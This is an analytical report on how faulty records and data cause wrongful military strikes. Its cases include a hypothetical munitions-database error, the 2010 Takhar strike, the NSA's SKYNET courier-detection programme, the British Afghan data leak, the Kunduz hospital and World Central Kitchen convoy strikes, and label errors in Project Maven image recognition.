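In a hypothetical example, a commander has approved an attack on a workshop that repairs rocket launchers, in a street of apartment buildings. Staff have estimated the harm to civilians assuming that the aircraft will drop a 250-pound bomb. Software then matches approved targets with units and munitions, using stock figures from a shared platform. A nearby air base received 40 of the 250-pound bombs the previous day, but a clerk has not entered the delivery, so the database shows none.

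A false zero in a supply record causes the software to remove the small bomb from the options and recommend a 2,000-pound bomb that the base has in stock. All the other data is correct, including the workshop's location in the target folder, the enemy's use of the workshop, and the no-strike list.

Staff still have a good chance to prevent the harm. A larger bomb needs a new estimate of civilian casualties, and a higher figure may lead the commander to wait, choose another unit or refer the decision to a superior. The danger is greatest if someone in a hurry reuses the old estimate for the larger bomb. But even a correct new estimate may not be enough, because the commander still believes he has no smaller bomb. He may accept civilian deaths that he would have refused if he had known one was in stock. A lawyer who asked whether a less harmful weapon was available would also be wrongly told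 that there was none.

Errors are easier to catch when the database lists bombs that the base doesn't have, because the crew sent to load them will find an empty shelf. If the database omits bombs that the base does have, nobody has a reason to go and look. Stock systems can therefore seem more reliable than they are, because the errors that users find and correct are the ones that interrupt their work. Even an error that the crew discover can endanger civilians by delaying an attack. While the crew look for another bomb, an attack planned for midnight, when the workshop's neighbours are indoors on the far side of the building, may be delayed until morning, when they are walking past it.

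Errors in readiness records could affect whether a crew sees the target before a strike. If a database wrongly lists an aircraft with a good camera as under repair, the software may recommend a missile fired from far away instead. The missile may be just as accurate, but no crew will be overhead to notice that the target database is out of date, for example because a workshop has closed and a family has moved into the building.

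Personnel records raise a similar problem. Loeb called the airman at Kandahar a combat controller, while the Los Angeles Times reported that he belonged to a tactical air control party, whose members had less advanced training. Software that assigned people by qualification code would depend on someone having entered the correct code.

This example is inferred from how such systems fit together, not drawn from a known strike. DefenseScoop connects the platform to the campaign against Iran but mentions no death that resulted from its data. That is weak reassurance, because this kind of error would be hard to find afterwards. After a strike destroyed an apartment building, investigators would examine the target folder and the coordinates, both of which are correct in the example. By then the clerk would probably have entered the delivery, and the database would show the 40 small bombs. To learn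 why the aircraft had carried a large one, the investigators would need a copy of the stock figures from when the software made its recommendation and a record of the options it had removed.

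## Records about people: Takhar, SKYNET and the British Afghan data leak

A record about a person is harder to check than a stock record, which a storekeeper can check by counting the bombs. The person may be in hiding and usually doesn't know the record exists. In the Afghan province of Takhar, American analysts linked one man's phone to another man's name. In Pakistan, an American programme called SKYNET searched millions of phone records for a few couriers. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence lost control of a list of Afghans who had asked for refuge from the Taliban.

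### Takhar, 2 September 2010

On 2 September 2010, American aircraft attacked a convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. The first announcement, *Air Strike Targets Senior Insurgent Leader* (Office of the Secretary of Defense Public Affairs, 2010), described a precision strike on a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan, a militant group. The military said the target was Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar.

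Provincial officials said the strike had killed ten civilians travelling with a parliamentary candidate, Abdul Wahid Khurasani, according to the Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010). Khurasani, who was wounded, said campaign posters clearly marked the vehicles. One of the dead was his relative and supporter Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001.

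Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, a study for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, investigated how the two men became one. She interviewed survivors, police, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. Extracts in emptywheel's *Killing democracy with bad intelligence* (2011) give the sequence:

1. A detainee in American custody gave information that led the unit to his relative, Muhammad Amin.
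2. Analysts monitored mobile phones to map a group of people connected with Amin.
3. One of the numbers Amin had been calling was Amanullah's. The analysts concluded that Amin had taken over its SIM card.
4. They treated "Zabet Amanullah" as an alias of Amin's and tracked the phone.

The call records may have been accurate. The mistake was in the third step, which tied a SIM card to the wrong man. The alias theory also let the analysts treat contrary evidence as confirmation. If a caller greeted the phone's owner as Amanullah, the analysts could conclude that Amin was using his false name.

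*Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) quotes a senior officer who told Clark that the unit was "targeting the telephones" and not tracking names. This method can follow a phone, but it doesn't establish who owns it. Somebody had to ask people in Takhar, where Amanullah was travelling with a candidate for parliament, but Clark found that the unit had acted with almost no intelligence from human sources.

#### The military's reply

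Ten days after the strike, a team from the NATO-led coalition (ISAF) and two Afghan ministries reported its assessment. In ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), the team's leader said he was "very confident" that the targeted man had been in the vehicle and had died. The team could not rule out civilian casualties. Even if the man with the tracked phone was in the vehicle and died, that would not establish that he was Amin.

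After Clark presented her evidence, the military still maintained that Amin and Amanullah were the same person. Clark's account has much better support. She reported that Amin was alive in Pakistan and had given an interview there, and she set out separate biographies of the two men. If the military were right, the man in Pakistan would have to be an impostor. The military may hold intercepts that outsiders cannot examine, but phone intelligence produced the disputed link, so more of it would not settle the question.

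The wrong name also changed how the military classified the other dead. ISAF counted eight to twelve bodyguards, while provincial officials counted ten civilians. Clark asked American military lawyers to clarify whether being near someone on the coalition's kill-or-capture list was enough to turn a presumed civilian into a presumed combatant. If it was, attributing one SIM card to the wrong person could lead the military to presume that everyone in a convoy was a combatant.

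### SKYNET's search for couriers

In Takhar, analysts began with a named suspect, but in Pakistan the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried a method that could produce suspects from the phone records of a whole population. Edward Snowden leaked the NSA's slides on the method, *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning*, dated 5 June 2012. The agency's analysts wanted to know whether software trained on a few phones used by al-Qaeda couriers could find other phones used in similar ways.

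The software analysed metadata, such as the time of a call and the phone's location, not what people said. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, it used about 80 variables for each user. A second set of NSA slides, *SKYNET*, lists behaviours of interest, including frequently changing SIM cards, frequently switching the phone off and only receiving calls. All of these can be innocent. Someone with no credit can only receive calls, and someone with unreliable electricity may switch the phone off to save the battery.

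The NSA had the phones of seven known couriers, or more exactly seven pairs of a phone number and a SIM identity. It tested the method as follows:

1. Set one of the seven pairs aside.
2. Train the software to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistani users, represented by 100,000 randomly chosen phones.
3. See whether the software picks out the pair that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for each of the seven.

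The best version was a random forest, a program that combines the results of many decision trees. When the analysts set it to catch half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of ordinary users. With more training examples, that share fell to 0.008 percent.

#### The base-rate arithmetic

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary users whom the software flags. An analyst looking at a flagged phone needs to know instead what share of flagged users are couriers. That figure depends on the base rate, the share of couriers in the whole population.

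The NSA scanned about 55 million phones. A false-alarm rate of 0.008 percent would produce about 4,400 wrong matches, and the earlier rate of 0.18 percent would produce about 99,000.

Suppose *N* of *P* users are couriers, and the software correctly flags a share *h* of them and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else. The share of flags that are correct is then *hN* ÷ (*hN* + *f*(*P* − *N*)). *P* is 55 million, *h* is 0.5 and *f* is 0.00008. The true number of couriers is not public, so the table gives results for several values of *N*.

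| Couriers among 55 million users | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4,400 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% |
| 8,800 | 4,400 | 4,400 | 50% |

Even if the country had a thousand couriers, nine out of ten flagged users would be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to any search of a large population for a small group, including the search by Israel's Lavender system in Gaza.

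A second check can greatly improve the odds, but it has to use different information. In the case of 100 couriers, a check that clears 99 percent of the innocent users and keeps 90 percent of the couriers would leave 44 innocent people and 45 couriers. An analyst who looks again at the same travel records will see the same suspicious journeys and may clear almost nobody.

#### Why seven couriers are too few

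The estimate of 4,400 assumes that the 0.008 percent figure is right, but that figure is based on little data. In a test on 100,000 phones, 0.008 percent is eight phones. With a count that small, the number of wrong matches could be between about 1,900 and 8,700 from chance alone, at 95 percent confidence.

The small number of couriers is a bigger problem. Catching one more or one fewer of the seven changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. To catch half of them, the analysts had to set the threshold near the middle courier's score, so a single courier with unusual habits could greatly change the threshold and therefore the false-alarm rate.

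The seven couriers may also have been too similar. If they worked for one network, or if two of the phones belonged to one man, software trained on six would easily find the seventh but do worse on couriers elsewhere. Six examples are too few for the software to learn how much couriers differ.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician of human rights abuses, called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the software. The NSA correctly avoided testing the software on couriers it had been trained on, but the slides don't mention the same precaution for ordinary users. A random forest can partly memorise its training examples, so testing it on the same ordinary users would make the false-alarm rate look too low. The assumption that none of the 100,000 was a courier matters less,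 because a random sample of that size would contain only about two couriers even if there were a thousand in the country.

To get more examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A report about a courier may also contain his brother's number or his taxi driver's. The training label, originally "known courier", now also covered people who appeared in such a report and travelled a lot. With these added examples, the false-alarm rate fell by a factor of more than 20, but the software did slightly worse on a measure of how highly it ranked couriers.

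When the NSA ran this version on all 55 million phones, six of the top 100 were phones it was already monitoring. Random selection would have produced 0.13 on average, so the software was clearly doing better than chance. But the NSA may have been monitoring some of those people because of the same travel habits the software looked for, and monitoring does not prove that anyone is a courier. Privacy SOS's *MIT and Harvard worked with NSA on SKYNET project* reports that the programme tracked an Al Jazeera journalist whom the US government had labelled a member of al-Qaeda. A reporter who travels to meet militants could easily have the same phone habits as a courier, although it is unclear whether the software or an older record first put him under suspicion.

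No strike has been publicly tied to SKYNET, so the evidence doesn't support headlines about thousands of deaths. Popular Science pointed out that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had refined the method, abandoned it or used it. If analysts only used the ranking to decide whose records to examine next, a wrong match would invade someone's privacy. It could lead to a death if somebody later treated the match as an identification, as the analysts in the Takhar case did with a SIM card.

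### The British spreadsheet

Records can also help an enemy decide whom to kill. In February 2022, an official at the British Ministry of Defence sent an Excel file to a trusted contact outside government to help establish which Afghan applicants were eligible for relocation to Britain. The applicants said their work with or for British forces had put them at risk from the Taliban, who had taken power the previous August.

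The file appeared to cover about 150 applicants but also held hidden data on more than 18,500 other applications, according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by the House of Commons Defence Committee. The ministry found out on 14 August 2023, when an anonymous Facebook user posted the details of ten people.

The government-commissioned *Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025) reports that the leak contained 33,000 lines of data on about 18,800 applicants and their families. The ministry had found more than 15,700 of the applicants ineligible. The rejections did not necessarily make them safer, because a Taliban commander might care more about an applicant's claim to have helped Britain than about whether a caseworker had accepted it.

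The committee called the breach "a foreseeable systemic failure" (Markson, 2026, *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*). Government guidance from June 2021 already required staff to check spreadsheets for hidden rows, columns and tabs before sharing them. In September 2021 the same relocation scheme had exposed the email addresses of 245 applicants. Copying the 150 entries into a new file would probably have prevented the larger leak.

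The ministry asked the High Court for an injunction, and from 1 September 2023 to 15 July 2025 a "super-injunction" barred anyone from revealing the leak or the existence of the order. According to the judge's final ruling, Chamberlain (2025), in *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, the ministry feared that many thousands could be killed or injured if the Taliban obtained the list. Secrecy gave the government time to move people out of Afghanistan, but it also kept those on the list from taking precautions. Partly for that reason, Chamberlain ordered an end to the injunction in May 2024, but the Court of Appeal overruled him.

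### Whether the leak led to killings

Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, examined how much danger the list had added. Between February and April 2025 he interviewed UN staff, academics, activists and resettled Afghans, among others. He also read human rights reports and looked through the leaked data without analysing every line. He described his evidence as "often anecdotal".

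Rimmer concluded that the list was unlikely to change a person's existing risk substantially. He found no clear evidence that the Taliban had it, and thought they were more interested by 2025 in current opponents than in people's old jobs. The Taliban had also inherited far more data from the former Afghan government, including biometric databases and a payroll system with about half a million records. Chamberlain lifted the injunction because of these findings.

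Rimmer cites a Human Rights Watch report that the Taliban used inherited employment records to identify former security personnel for arrest and execution between August and October 2021. Such records had therefore already led to deaths, and the dispute is over whether the British list led to more.

The argument from inherited data is weak for some people on the list. Sara de Jong, a professor who studies the protection of Afghan interpreters, told MPs that the Afghan government had never held data on interpreters, drivers and mechanics who worked for the British Army (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). When MPs put this to Rimmer, he replied that a detailed assessment by group had been outside his terms of reference (House of Commons Defence Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

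Secrecy limited his work too. Some of the people he interviewed did not know about the leak, so he could not question them about it freely. One source, known as Person A, told him that the Taliban were running a campaign of deliberate killing. He looked for corroboration, found none and told ministers about the claim. His review says that he could not definitively rule out an additional threat. The Defence Committee judged the review independent and fair, but not a definitive assessment of the risk.

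In October 2025 the charity Refugee Legal Support, working with de Jong and the criminologist Victoria Canning, published a survey of 350 Afghans. The ministry had notified 231 of them that the leak included their data. Forty-nine of those 231 reported that a relative or colleague had been killed as a direct result of the leak, according to the University of York's *New research reveals human cost of Ministry of Defence Afghan data leak* (2025).

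Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) gives 28 reports of dead relatives and 21 of dead colleagues, but the EU asylum agency's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces* reverses the two numbers and counts them among all 350 respondents. The total is 49 in both, which would be 21 percent of the notified group but 14 percent of all respondents.

The 49 reports may not represent 49 deaths, because two colleagues may have reported the same killing and one respondent may have lost several people. No one can scale the figure up to all 18,800 applicants either, because bereaved people may have been more willing to answer and some of those in the worst danger may have been impossible to reach.

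The cause of the deaths is hardest to establish. Respondents judged it themselves, and most had learned of the leak only in July 2025, so they had to look back over more than three years. De Jong told the committee that the link was "not something that we can establish", and said the secrecy made it harder. Rafi Hottak, a former interpreter, described a man who had moved his father to Iran for safety. An uncle took the father's place in the family home, and a few days later the Taliban raided it and killed the uncle. Hottak said he could not prove that the leak had caused any of the cases he knew.

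Rimmer's review and the survey conflict less than they seem to. Rimmer looked mainly for an organised campaign, but a local commander could use a name from the list without being part of a campaign. The survey asked affected people directly, which Rimmer mostly could not do, but it recorded what they believed about why someone had died. The leak may have led to killings, but there is no public proof that it caused any particular killing.

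The ministry is best placed to test whether the leak led to deaths, because it knows who was in the file and who applied later. It could compare death rates in the two groups by date, counting interpreters and soldiers separately. A higher rate among people in the file, starting after February 2022, would be evidence that the leak led to deaths, but not proof, since the earlier applicants may have been better known to the Taliban. The ministry would first have to collect reports of deaths and threats. When it notified the affected Afghans in July 2025, it gave them no central contact point for making such reports.

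## Kunduz hospital, 2015, and the World Central Kitchen convoy, 2024

Aid organisations give armed forces their locations and routes to keep aid workers from being attacked by mistake, an exchange known as deconfliction. The danger is that the people who fire the weapons never see this information, whereas the leaked British list was dangerous because the Taliban might read it. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital whose coordinates were on the US no-strike list. In Gaza in April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers on a mission that the Israeli military had approved.

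### How the gunship came to aim at the hospital

The hospital was a trauma centre run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. On 29 September 2015, the day after the Taliban took most of Kunduz, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several recipients in the American and NATO chains of command. In his *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, who led US forces in Afghanistan, acknowledged that his headquarters had received the coordinates and distributed them to subordinate headquarters. According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, which US Central Command (CENTCOM) issued with its investigation in April 2016, the coordinates were correct and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike list.

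By the night of 2 October, American special forces had been fighting in and around Kunduz for nearly five days. Their Afghan partners wanted to clear a former headquarters of the National Directorate of Security (NDS), the Afghan intelligence service, where they believed insurgents were hiding. The American commander agreed to keep an AC-130 gunship on standby. He stayed at the police compound his team was using and could see neither the NDS building nor the hospital, which were about 400 metres apart.

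The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without the usual crew briefing or the no-strike data, to help troops under fire. Those troops turned out not to need it, so commanders diverted it to Kunduz. On the way, an electronic fault stopped the crew from sending video, email or text messages, though they could still speak to forces on the ground and to their headquarters.

Near the city, the crew thought someone had fired a missile at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the mission area. An American controller on the ground then gave them the correct coordinates of the NDS building. But the aircraft's sensors were less accurate at that distance, and its fire control system placed the coordinates in an open field more than 300 metres from the building. At eight miles, a sensor that points 1.3 degrees off will miss by that much.

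The crew saw a field instead of a headquarters, so they looked for a building that matched the controller's description. The closest large building was the hospital. It roughly matched what the Afghan soldiers had told the American commander about the NDS headquarters, but many places in a city could fit the description of a large building near a field.

The crew had another chance to find the right building when the gunship returned to its original orbit and its system correctly pointed to the NDS headquarters. CENTCOM recorded that they nevertheless turned their weapons back to the hospital, the building they had first looked at. Their distrust of the system is understandable, because it had just directed them to an empty field, but distance had probably caused that error and they were now close again. They had also seen no hostile activity at the hospital.

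The commander on the ground asked the crew to attack, relying mainly on information from his Afghan partners. The investigators found that he lacked the authority to order the attack in those circumstances, and that neither he nor the crew had taken appropriate steps to verify the target.

### The last check at headquarters

One minute before firing, the crew told their operational headquarters at Bagram Airfield that they were about to attack, and gave the hospital's coordinates as the target. The headquarters had the hospital's location and access to the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the target was the hospital. Staff had no video from the gunship and believed that troops on the ground needed immediate protection.

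Unlike the entry for the embassy in Belgrade, the hospital's entry was correct, so a simple check of the target against the list would have exposed the mistake. Campbell said one of the failures that contributed to the strike was the lack of a single system for vetting proposed targets against the list.

Such a system could measure the distance from a proposed aimpoint to every protected site and warn the staff when it was below a set limit. If the limit is only a few metres, the software may miss a hospital because its record marks the front gate and the crew is aiming at a ward. A limit of 500 metres would also have triggered a warning for the NDS building, and staff who see many such warnings may start to ignore them. A limit of 100 or 200 metres would probably have distinguished the two buildings.

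The software would also have to check the location the crew was aiming at. If staff had looked up the intended target, the NDS headquarters, they would have found no hospital there. The crew could have caught the error without a no-strike list by comparing the coordinates they sent to Bagram with the ones they had received from the controller, which were for a point about 400 metres away.

### Half an hour or an hour

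The crew opened fire at 2:08 a.m. MSF staff reached American officials by telephone at about 2:19, but the headquarters and the special forces commander took roughly 18 more minutes to understand what was happening. With fighting all around the city, it was not clear at first who was attacking the hospital.

The two American accounts differ on how the firing ended. According to Campbell's statement of November 2015, the gunship had already stopped firing by the time US forces realised the mistake at 2:37. According to CENTCOM's later summary, the commander on the ground worked out what was happening and halted the strike at about 2:38. If Campbell's version is right, the calls from the hospital did not shorten the attack.

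MSF (2015) put the end of the attack much later, between 3:00 and 3:15, which would make it about an hour long. It also reported that the aircraft had precisely and repeatedly hit the main building, which held the intensive care unit and the emergency rooms.

Campbell gave the toll as 30 dead and 37 injured. MSF (2016) later counted 42 dead, including 14 of its staff. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reported the same total from a briefing by CENTCOM's new commander, General Joseph Votel. CENTCOM relied mainly on MSF for these figures and had not verified them independently.

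### Whether the crew knew it was a hospital

MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack seemed to have "a purpose to kill and destroy", Common Dreams (2015) reported. He also said that MSF did not know why it had happened and had no view from the cockpit. Kate Clark, who had investigated the Takhar strike, also doubted that the attack was a mistake. In *MSF Investigation*, she argued that some of the first American statements appeared to be false and that MSF's findings showed how difficult it would have been to hit the hospital by accident.

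The precise, repeated fire is good evidence that the crew meant to hit that building, but weak evidence that they knew it was a hospital, because a crew that had mistaken it for the NDS headquarters would have fired just as precisely. The official account also explains the error in detail, much of it embarrassing to the military. Its main weakness is that American officers were investigating American forces. Campbell brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan, and their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses, but much of the evidence remained classified.

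In its own review, MSF (2015) asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body. The American and Afghan governments had not consented by November 2015.

CENTCOM (2016) reported that 16 service members, including a general, had faced possible disciplinary action. Commanders removed some from their posts or from Afghanistan and gave others reprimands, counselling or retraining. Campbell concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. CENTCOM did not call this a war crime because it said the term is "typically reserved for intentional acts".

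Campbell blamed the strike primarily on human error. That is fair to the crew, who had correct coordinates and, by the time they fired, a system that pointed to the right building. It is less fair to the staff at Bagram, who had one minute to recognise the coordinates and no single system to help them. The early take-off was a failure to deliver data, and it left the crew without a list of their own to consult when the headquarters missed the match.

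The military addressed several of these faults. It verified the coordinates of MSF's hospitals and similar sites in Afghanistan, and it began loading the no-strike database onto aircraft in advance, so that an early departure or a broken data link would be less likely to leave crews without it. It also gave MSF a direct contact at its command centre. Campbell ordered staff to use CENTCOM's no-strike database, but the published measures do not include an automatic warning when an aimpoint is close to a protected site.

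### Where the convoy's details stopped

World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity, had arranged its journey of 1 April 2024 with the Israeli military in far more detail than coordinates alone would provide. The fullest public account is by Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian Defence Force. The Australian government appointed him because one of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, and published his findings as *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). He spoke to the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), WCK and its security contractor, Solace Global, and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video.

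The details passed through several offices:

1. WCK filled in a template with the task, the vehicles, the route and the names and photographs of its staff. It sent this to the Coordination and Liaison Administration (CLA), part of the Israeli defence ministry's unit for civilian affairs in Gaza.
2. The CLA translated the approved details and sent them to Southern Command, the military headquarters in charge of Gaza.
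3. Southern Command issued an operations order for the delivery, which was arriving by sea. The order dealt mainly with activity around the jetty.
4. The movements of the trucks and WCK's own vehicles to and from the jetty were in a separate annex, which staff distributed within Southern Command some hours later.

The IDF's inquiry found that the higher levels of Southern Command had not passed the details down to the brigade and the drone operator. Binskin was less definite, citing a failure to "fully disseminate and/or fully read" the order and its annex. The brigade's officers bear more of the blame if the annex arrived and nobody opened it than if it never reached them. Sending the movement details separately and later made either failure more likely.

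### What the brigade believed it saw

The convoy left the jetty late, after WCK had trouble getting approval to move. Locally hired guards joined it at a WCK centre on the way. As the trucks pulled out, a guard on top of the third one fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, who later guided the strikes, saw this as consistent with Hamas hijacking the convoy.

The guards were supposed to be unarmed, and the CLA said it would have refused a request for armed guards. Binskin could not establish how they got weapons, or rule out that WCK had unknowingly hired a contractor with links to Hamas.

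The brigade asked the CLA about the armed men. The CLA could not reach the convoy, so it tried other contacts and eventually reached WCK's headquarters in the United States. Staff there sent a WhatsApp message to a colleague at the warehouse in Gaza, who replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the drones had attacked.

Meanwhile the trucks had reached the warehouse, and WCK's vehicles parked outside. Between 15 and 20 people, including two to four gunmen, moved around WCK's vehicles. The IDF's fire control centre had not noticed the pickups joining the convoy, according to Ynet's *IDF admits to fatal missteps in misidentification of aid workers in Gaza*. Using only the drone video, brigade officers classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked for permission to strike the vehicles. Their superiors refused because the aid trucks were too close, and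 the division commander said there should be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

As people got into the vehicles to leave, a drone operator thought he saw a WCK driver put a gun into one. Military officials later said at a briefing that the object appeared to have been a bag (Michigan Public, 2024). The gunmen had left in another vehicle, which drove north. A second drone followed it for about three minutes, but the officers decided they did not have enough time to attack before the men went into another warehouse.

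WCK's three vehicles drove towards the coast. The brigade staff decided that the vehicles were now legitimate targets because they had left the aid trucks, although an attack in that zone needed the division commander's approval. The drones struck the vehicles one after another between 11:09 and 11:13 p.m. Two people survived the first strike and ran to the second vehicle. Two survivors of the second strike then ran to the third vehicle, and nobody survived the strike on it.

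### Markings and the dispute over knowledge

WCK called the strikes a direct attack and asked for an impartial international investigation. It pointed out that its vehicles had the charity's logo on their roofs and said that "everybody at the IDF" knew its movements. The IDF replied that the officers had believed they were attacking Hamas and that the logos were not visible to its cameras at night.

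Both statements about the logos can be true, because a logo that is clear in daylight may be invisible to a drone's camera after dark. CENTCOM had described a similar problem at Kunduz, where the crew could not readily see a recognised medical symbol on the hospital. The aid trucks had no WCK markings because the charity wanted to discourage looting. Even a visible logo might not have prevented the attack in Gaza, since officers who suspected a hijacking could have thought Hamas had taken a marked vehicle.

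The Israeli military knew WCK's plans, as WCK said, but the officers who ordered the strikes may not have known whose vehicles they were. Binskin concluded that they had not knowingly attacked WCK, but the video he watched had no sound, so he could not hear what the operators said to each other. British media had also reported that a senior brigade officer involved in the strikes had signed a letter in January calling for restrictions on aid to Gaza. Binskin left that matter to the military's chief lawyer, the Military Advocate General.

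In the Australian Greens' *Binskin's report whitewashes Israeli attack on World Central Kitchen aid workers* (2024), Senator Mehreen Faruqi dismissed the finding, noting that Binskin had no investigative powers. Frankcom's family called for a criminal investigation, the Australian news agency AAP reported. The lack of powers is a weakness, since Binskin depended on the IDF for much of his evidence. But "whitewash" is too strong for a report that attributes most of the deaths to a breach of the IDF's own rules.

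The IDF completed its first inquiry in less than 72 hours. Binskin pointed out that its public statement of 5 April, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *IDF Investigation of Airstrike on Killing of World Central Kitchen Aid Workers* (2024), left out the failure to pass on the convoy's details and the trouble with the markings. In the passage quoted in the Cyprus Mail's *Israel sacks two officers after grave errors in strike on aid workers* (2024), the IDF blamed mistaken identification, poor decisions and a breach of procedure. Readers of the statement therefore could not learn why the brigade had been unaware of an approved convoy.

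The IDF removed a major and a reserve colonel from their posts and formally reprimanded three more senior officers, including the head of Southern Command. In August 2024 the Military Advocate General was still considering whether to order a criminal investigation.

### Would the missing annex have saved them?

Binskin's account suggests that human judgement mattered more than missing data. He attributed one death, in the first vehicle, to the mistaken identification and the failure to follow the division commander's direction. The other six people died because the brigade fired on the second and third vehicles without making the new identifications its rules required. The brigade could have followed both the direction and the rules without knowing WCK's plans.

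The annex would probably still have helped, because the brigade would have learned from it that WCK's vehicles were part of the operation. But the plan did not mention armed guards, so an officer who read it might have become more suspicious of the gunmen. The trucks had also left the agreed route, and WCK's staff later decided to drive straight to Rafah instead of returning to their centre. Binskin found that neither change influenced the decision to strike. But in another case, an officer who compared an old plan with live video could mistake an innocent detour for a sign of a hijacking.

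The most useful safeguard would have been a quick way to ask WCK's team about the guns. Binskin thought direct, real-time contact between the CLA and the aid workers would probably have cleared up the confusion before the attack.

### Changes to deconfliction in Gaza

After the strikes, the IDF changed how officers approve attacks and had senior commanders brief troops in person on the rules. It also set up a Joint Coordination Cell, where the CLA, Southern Command and aid organisations hold daily and weekly meetings. When Binskin visited in May 2024, the cell was still new and, in his view, needed further development. It could make plans easier to circulate, but it was not an operations centre, so it was not designed to answer an urgent question about a moving convoy.

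WCK resumed work in Gaza on 29 April without confirmation that anything had changed, because it judged the risk of people starving to be greater than the risk to its staff. Solace Global said coordination with the CLA had improved. Australia was still pressing Israel for reform in August, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Special Adviser report on Israel's response to the IDF strikes* (2024).

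Binskin recommended reliable live communications, markers visible by day and night, and sharing the GPS positions of aid vehicles with the IDF. GPS would solve the problem of outdated plans, but aid organisations would have to let one side in a war track their staff continuously, which Binskin acknowledged would take a high degree of trust. The positions would also have to appear on the screens of the drone operators and the officers who direct them. If only the CLA received them, the brigade could again attack a vehicle that the CLA knew was carrying aid workers.

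## Labelled images in Project Maven

The drone operator in Gaza apparently mistook a bag for a gun. Image-recognition software can learn the same kind of mistake from the people who label its training images, and then repeat it for everyone who uses it. The best-known American military example of such software is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video. Its results now appear in the software that US forces use to choose targets, including in the 2026 war against Iran.

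### How people teach software to recognise a tank

Making such a system takes five steps:

1. Developers write a list of categories, such as "tank", "truck" and "person", with instructions for telling them apart.
2. Annotators go through satellite photographs or video stills, draw a box around each object and name it from the list.
3. The developers set some of the labelled images aside for testing.
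4. A program called the model produces its own boxes and names for the remaining images. Training software compares them with the annotators' labels and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference, over and over again.
5. The developers run the model on the images they set aside and count how often it agrees with the labels.

A single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Maven. Comparing the algorithm's output with these labels measures its agreement with the annotators, which is the same as accuracy only if the annotators were right.

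Labels can be wrong because the categories are unclear. If the list includes "military vehicle" and "civilian vehicle", two careful annotators may disagree about a pickup with an empty gun mount. Poor imagery causes other errors. In a satellite photograph where each pixel covers half a metre, a car is about ten pixels long and a rifle about two. An annotator who has to choose a label will guess, and the saved label will look the same as one the annotator was sure of.

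Labellers also need expertise. Someone who usually labels street scenes can tell a truck from a bus, but may not know a missile launcher from a mobile crane with its arm folded. Developers can ask three people to label each image and keep the majority's answer to catch careless mistakes, but this doesn't help if none of the three has ever seen a launcher. Decoys can fool even experts, and a model trained on images of inflatable tanks labelled "tank" will learn to identify the decoys as tanks.

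Some labels describe things that a camera cannot record. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that if fighters misuse one ambulance, a system might treat all ambulances as targets. One such image among 10,000 would probably not have that effect. The danger is greater if annotators are told to label vehicles by who was using them, because an ambulance carrying fighters looks the same from above as one carrying patients.

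Correctly labelled images can also lead to errors if they don't show the conditions in which a model is used. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. Developers can fix this by adding labelled images from the new place. Manson explained in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, that the Americans supporting Ukraine gathered more satellite imagery and had the algorithms retrained overnight.

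### A 95 percent score for a model that is right 90 percent of the time

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 test images into missile launchers and other vehicles. Annotators mislabelled 50 of the images, or 5 percent. The same annotators labelled the training images, so the model has learned their mistake and repeats it on all 50. It also makes 50 errors of its own on the correctly labelled images.

| Test images | Number | Agrees with the label | Really right |
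|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct, model right | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Label correct, model wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Label wrong, model repeats the mistake | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 900 |

The developers report 95 percent accuracy, but the model is right 90 percent of the time, so it makes twice as many errors as the test shows.

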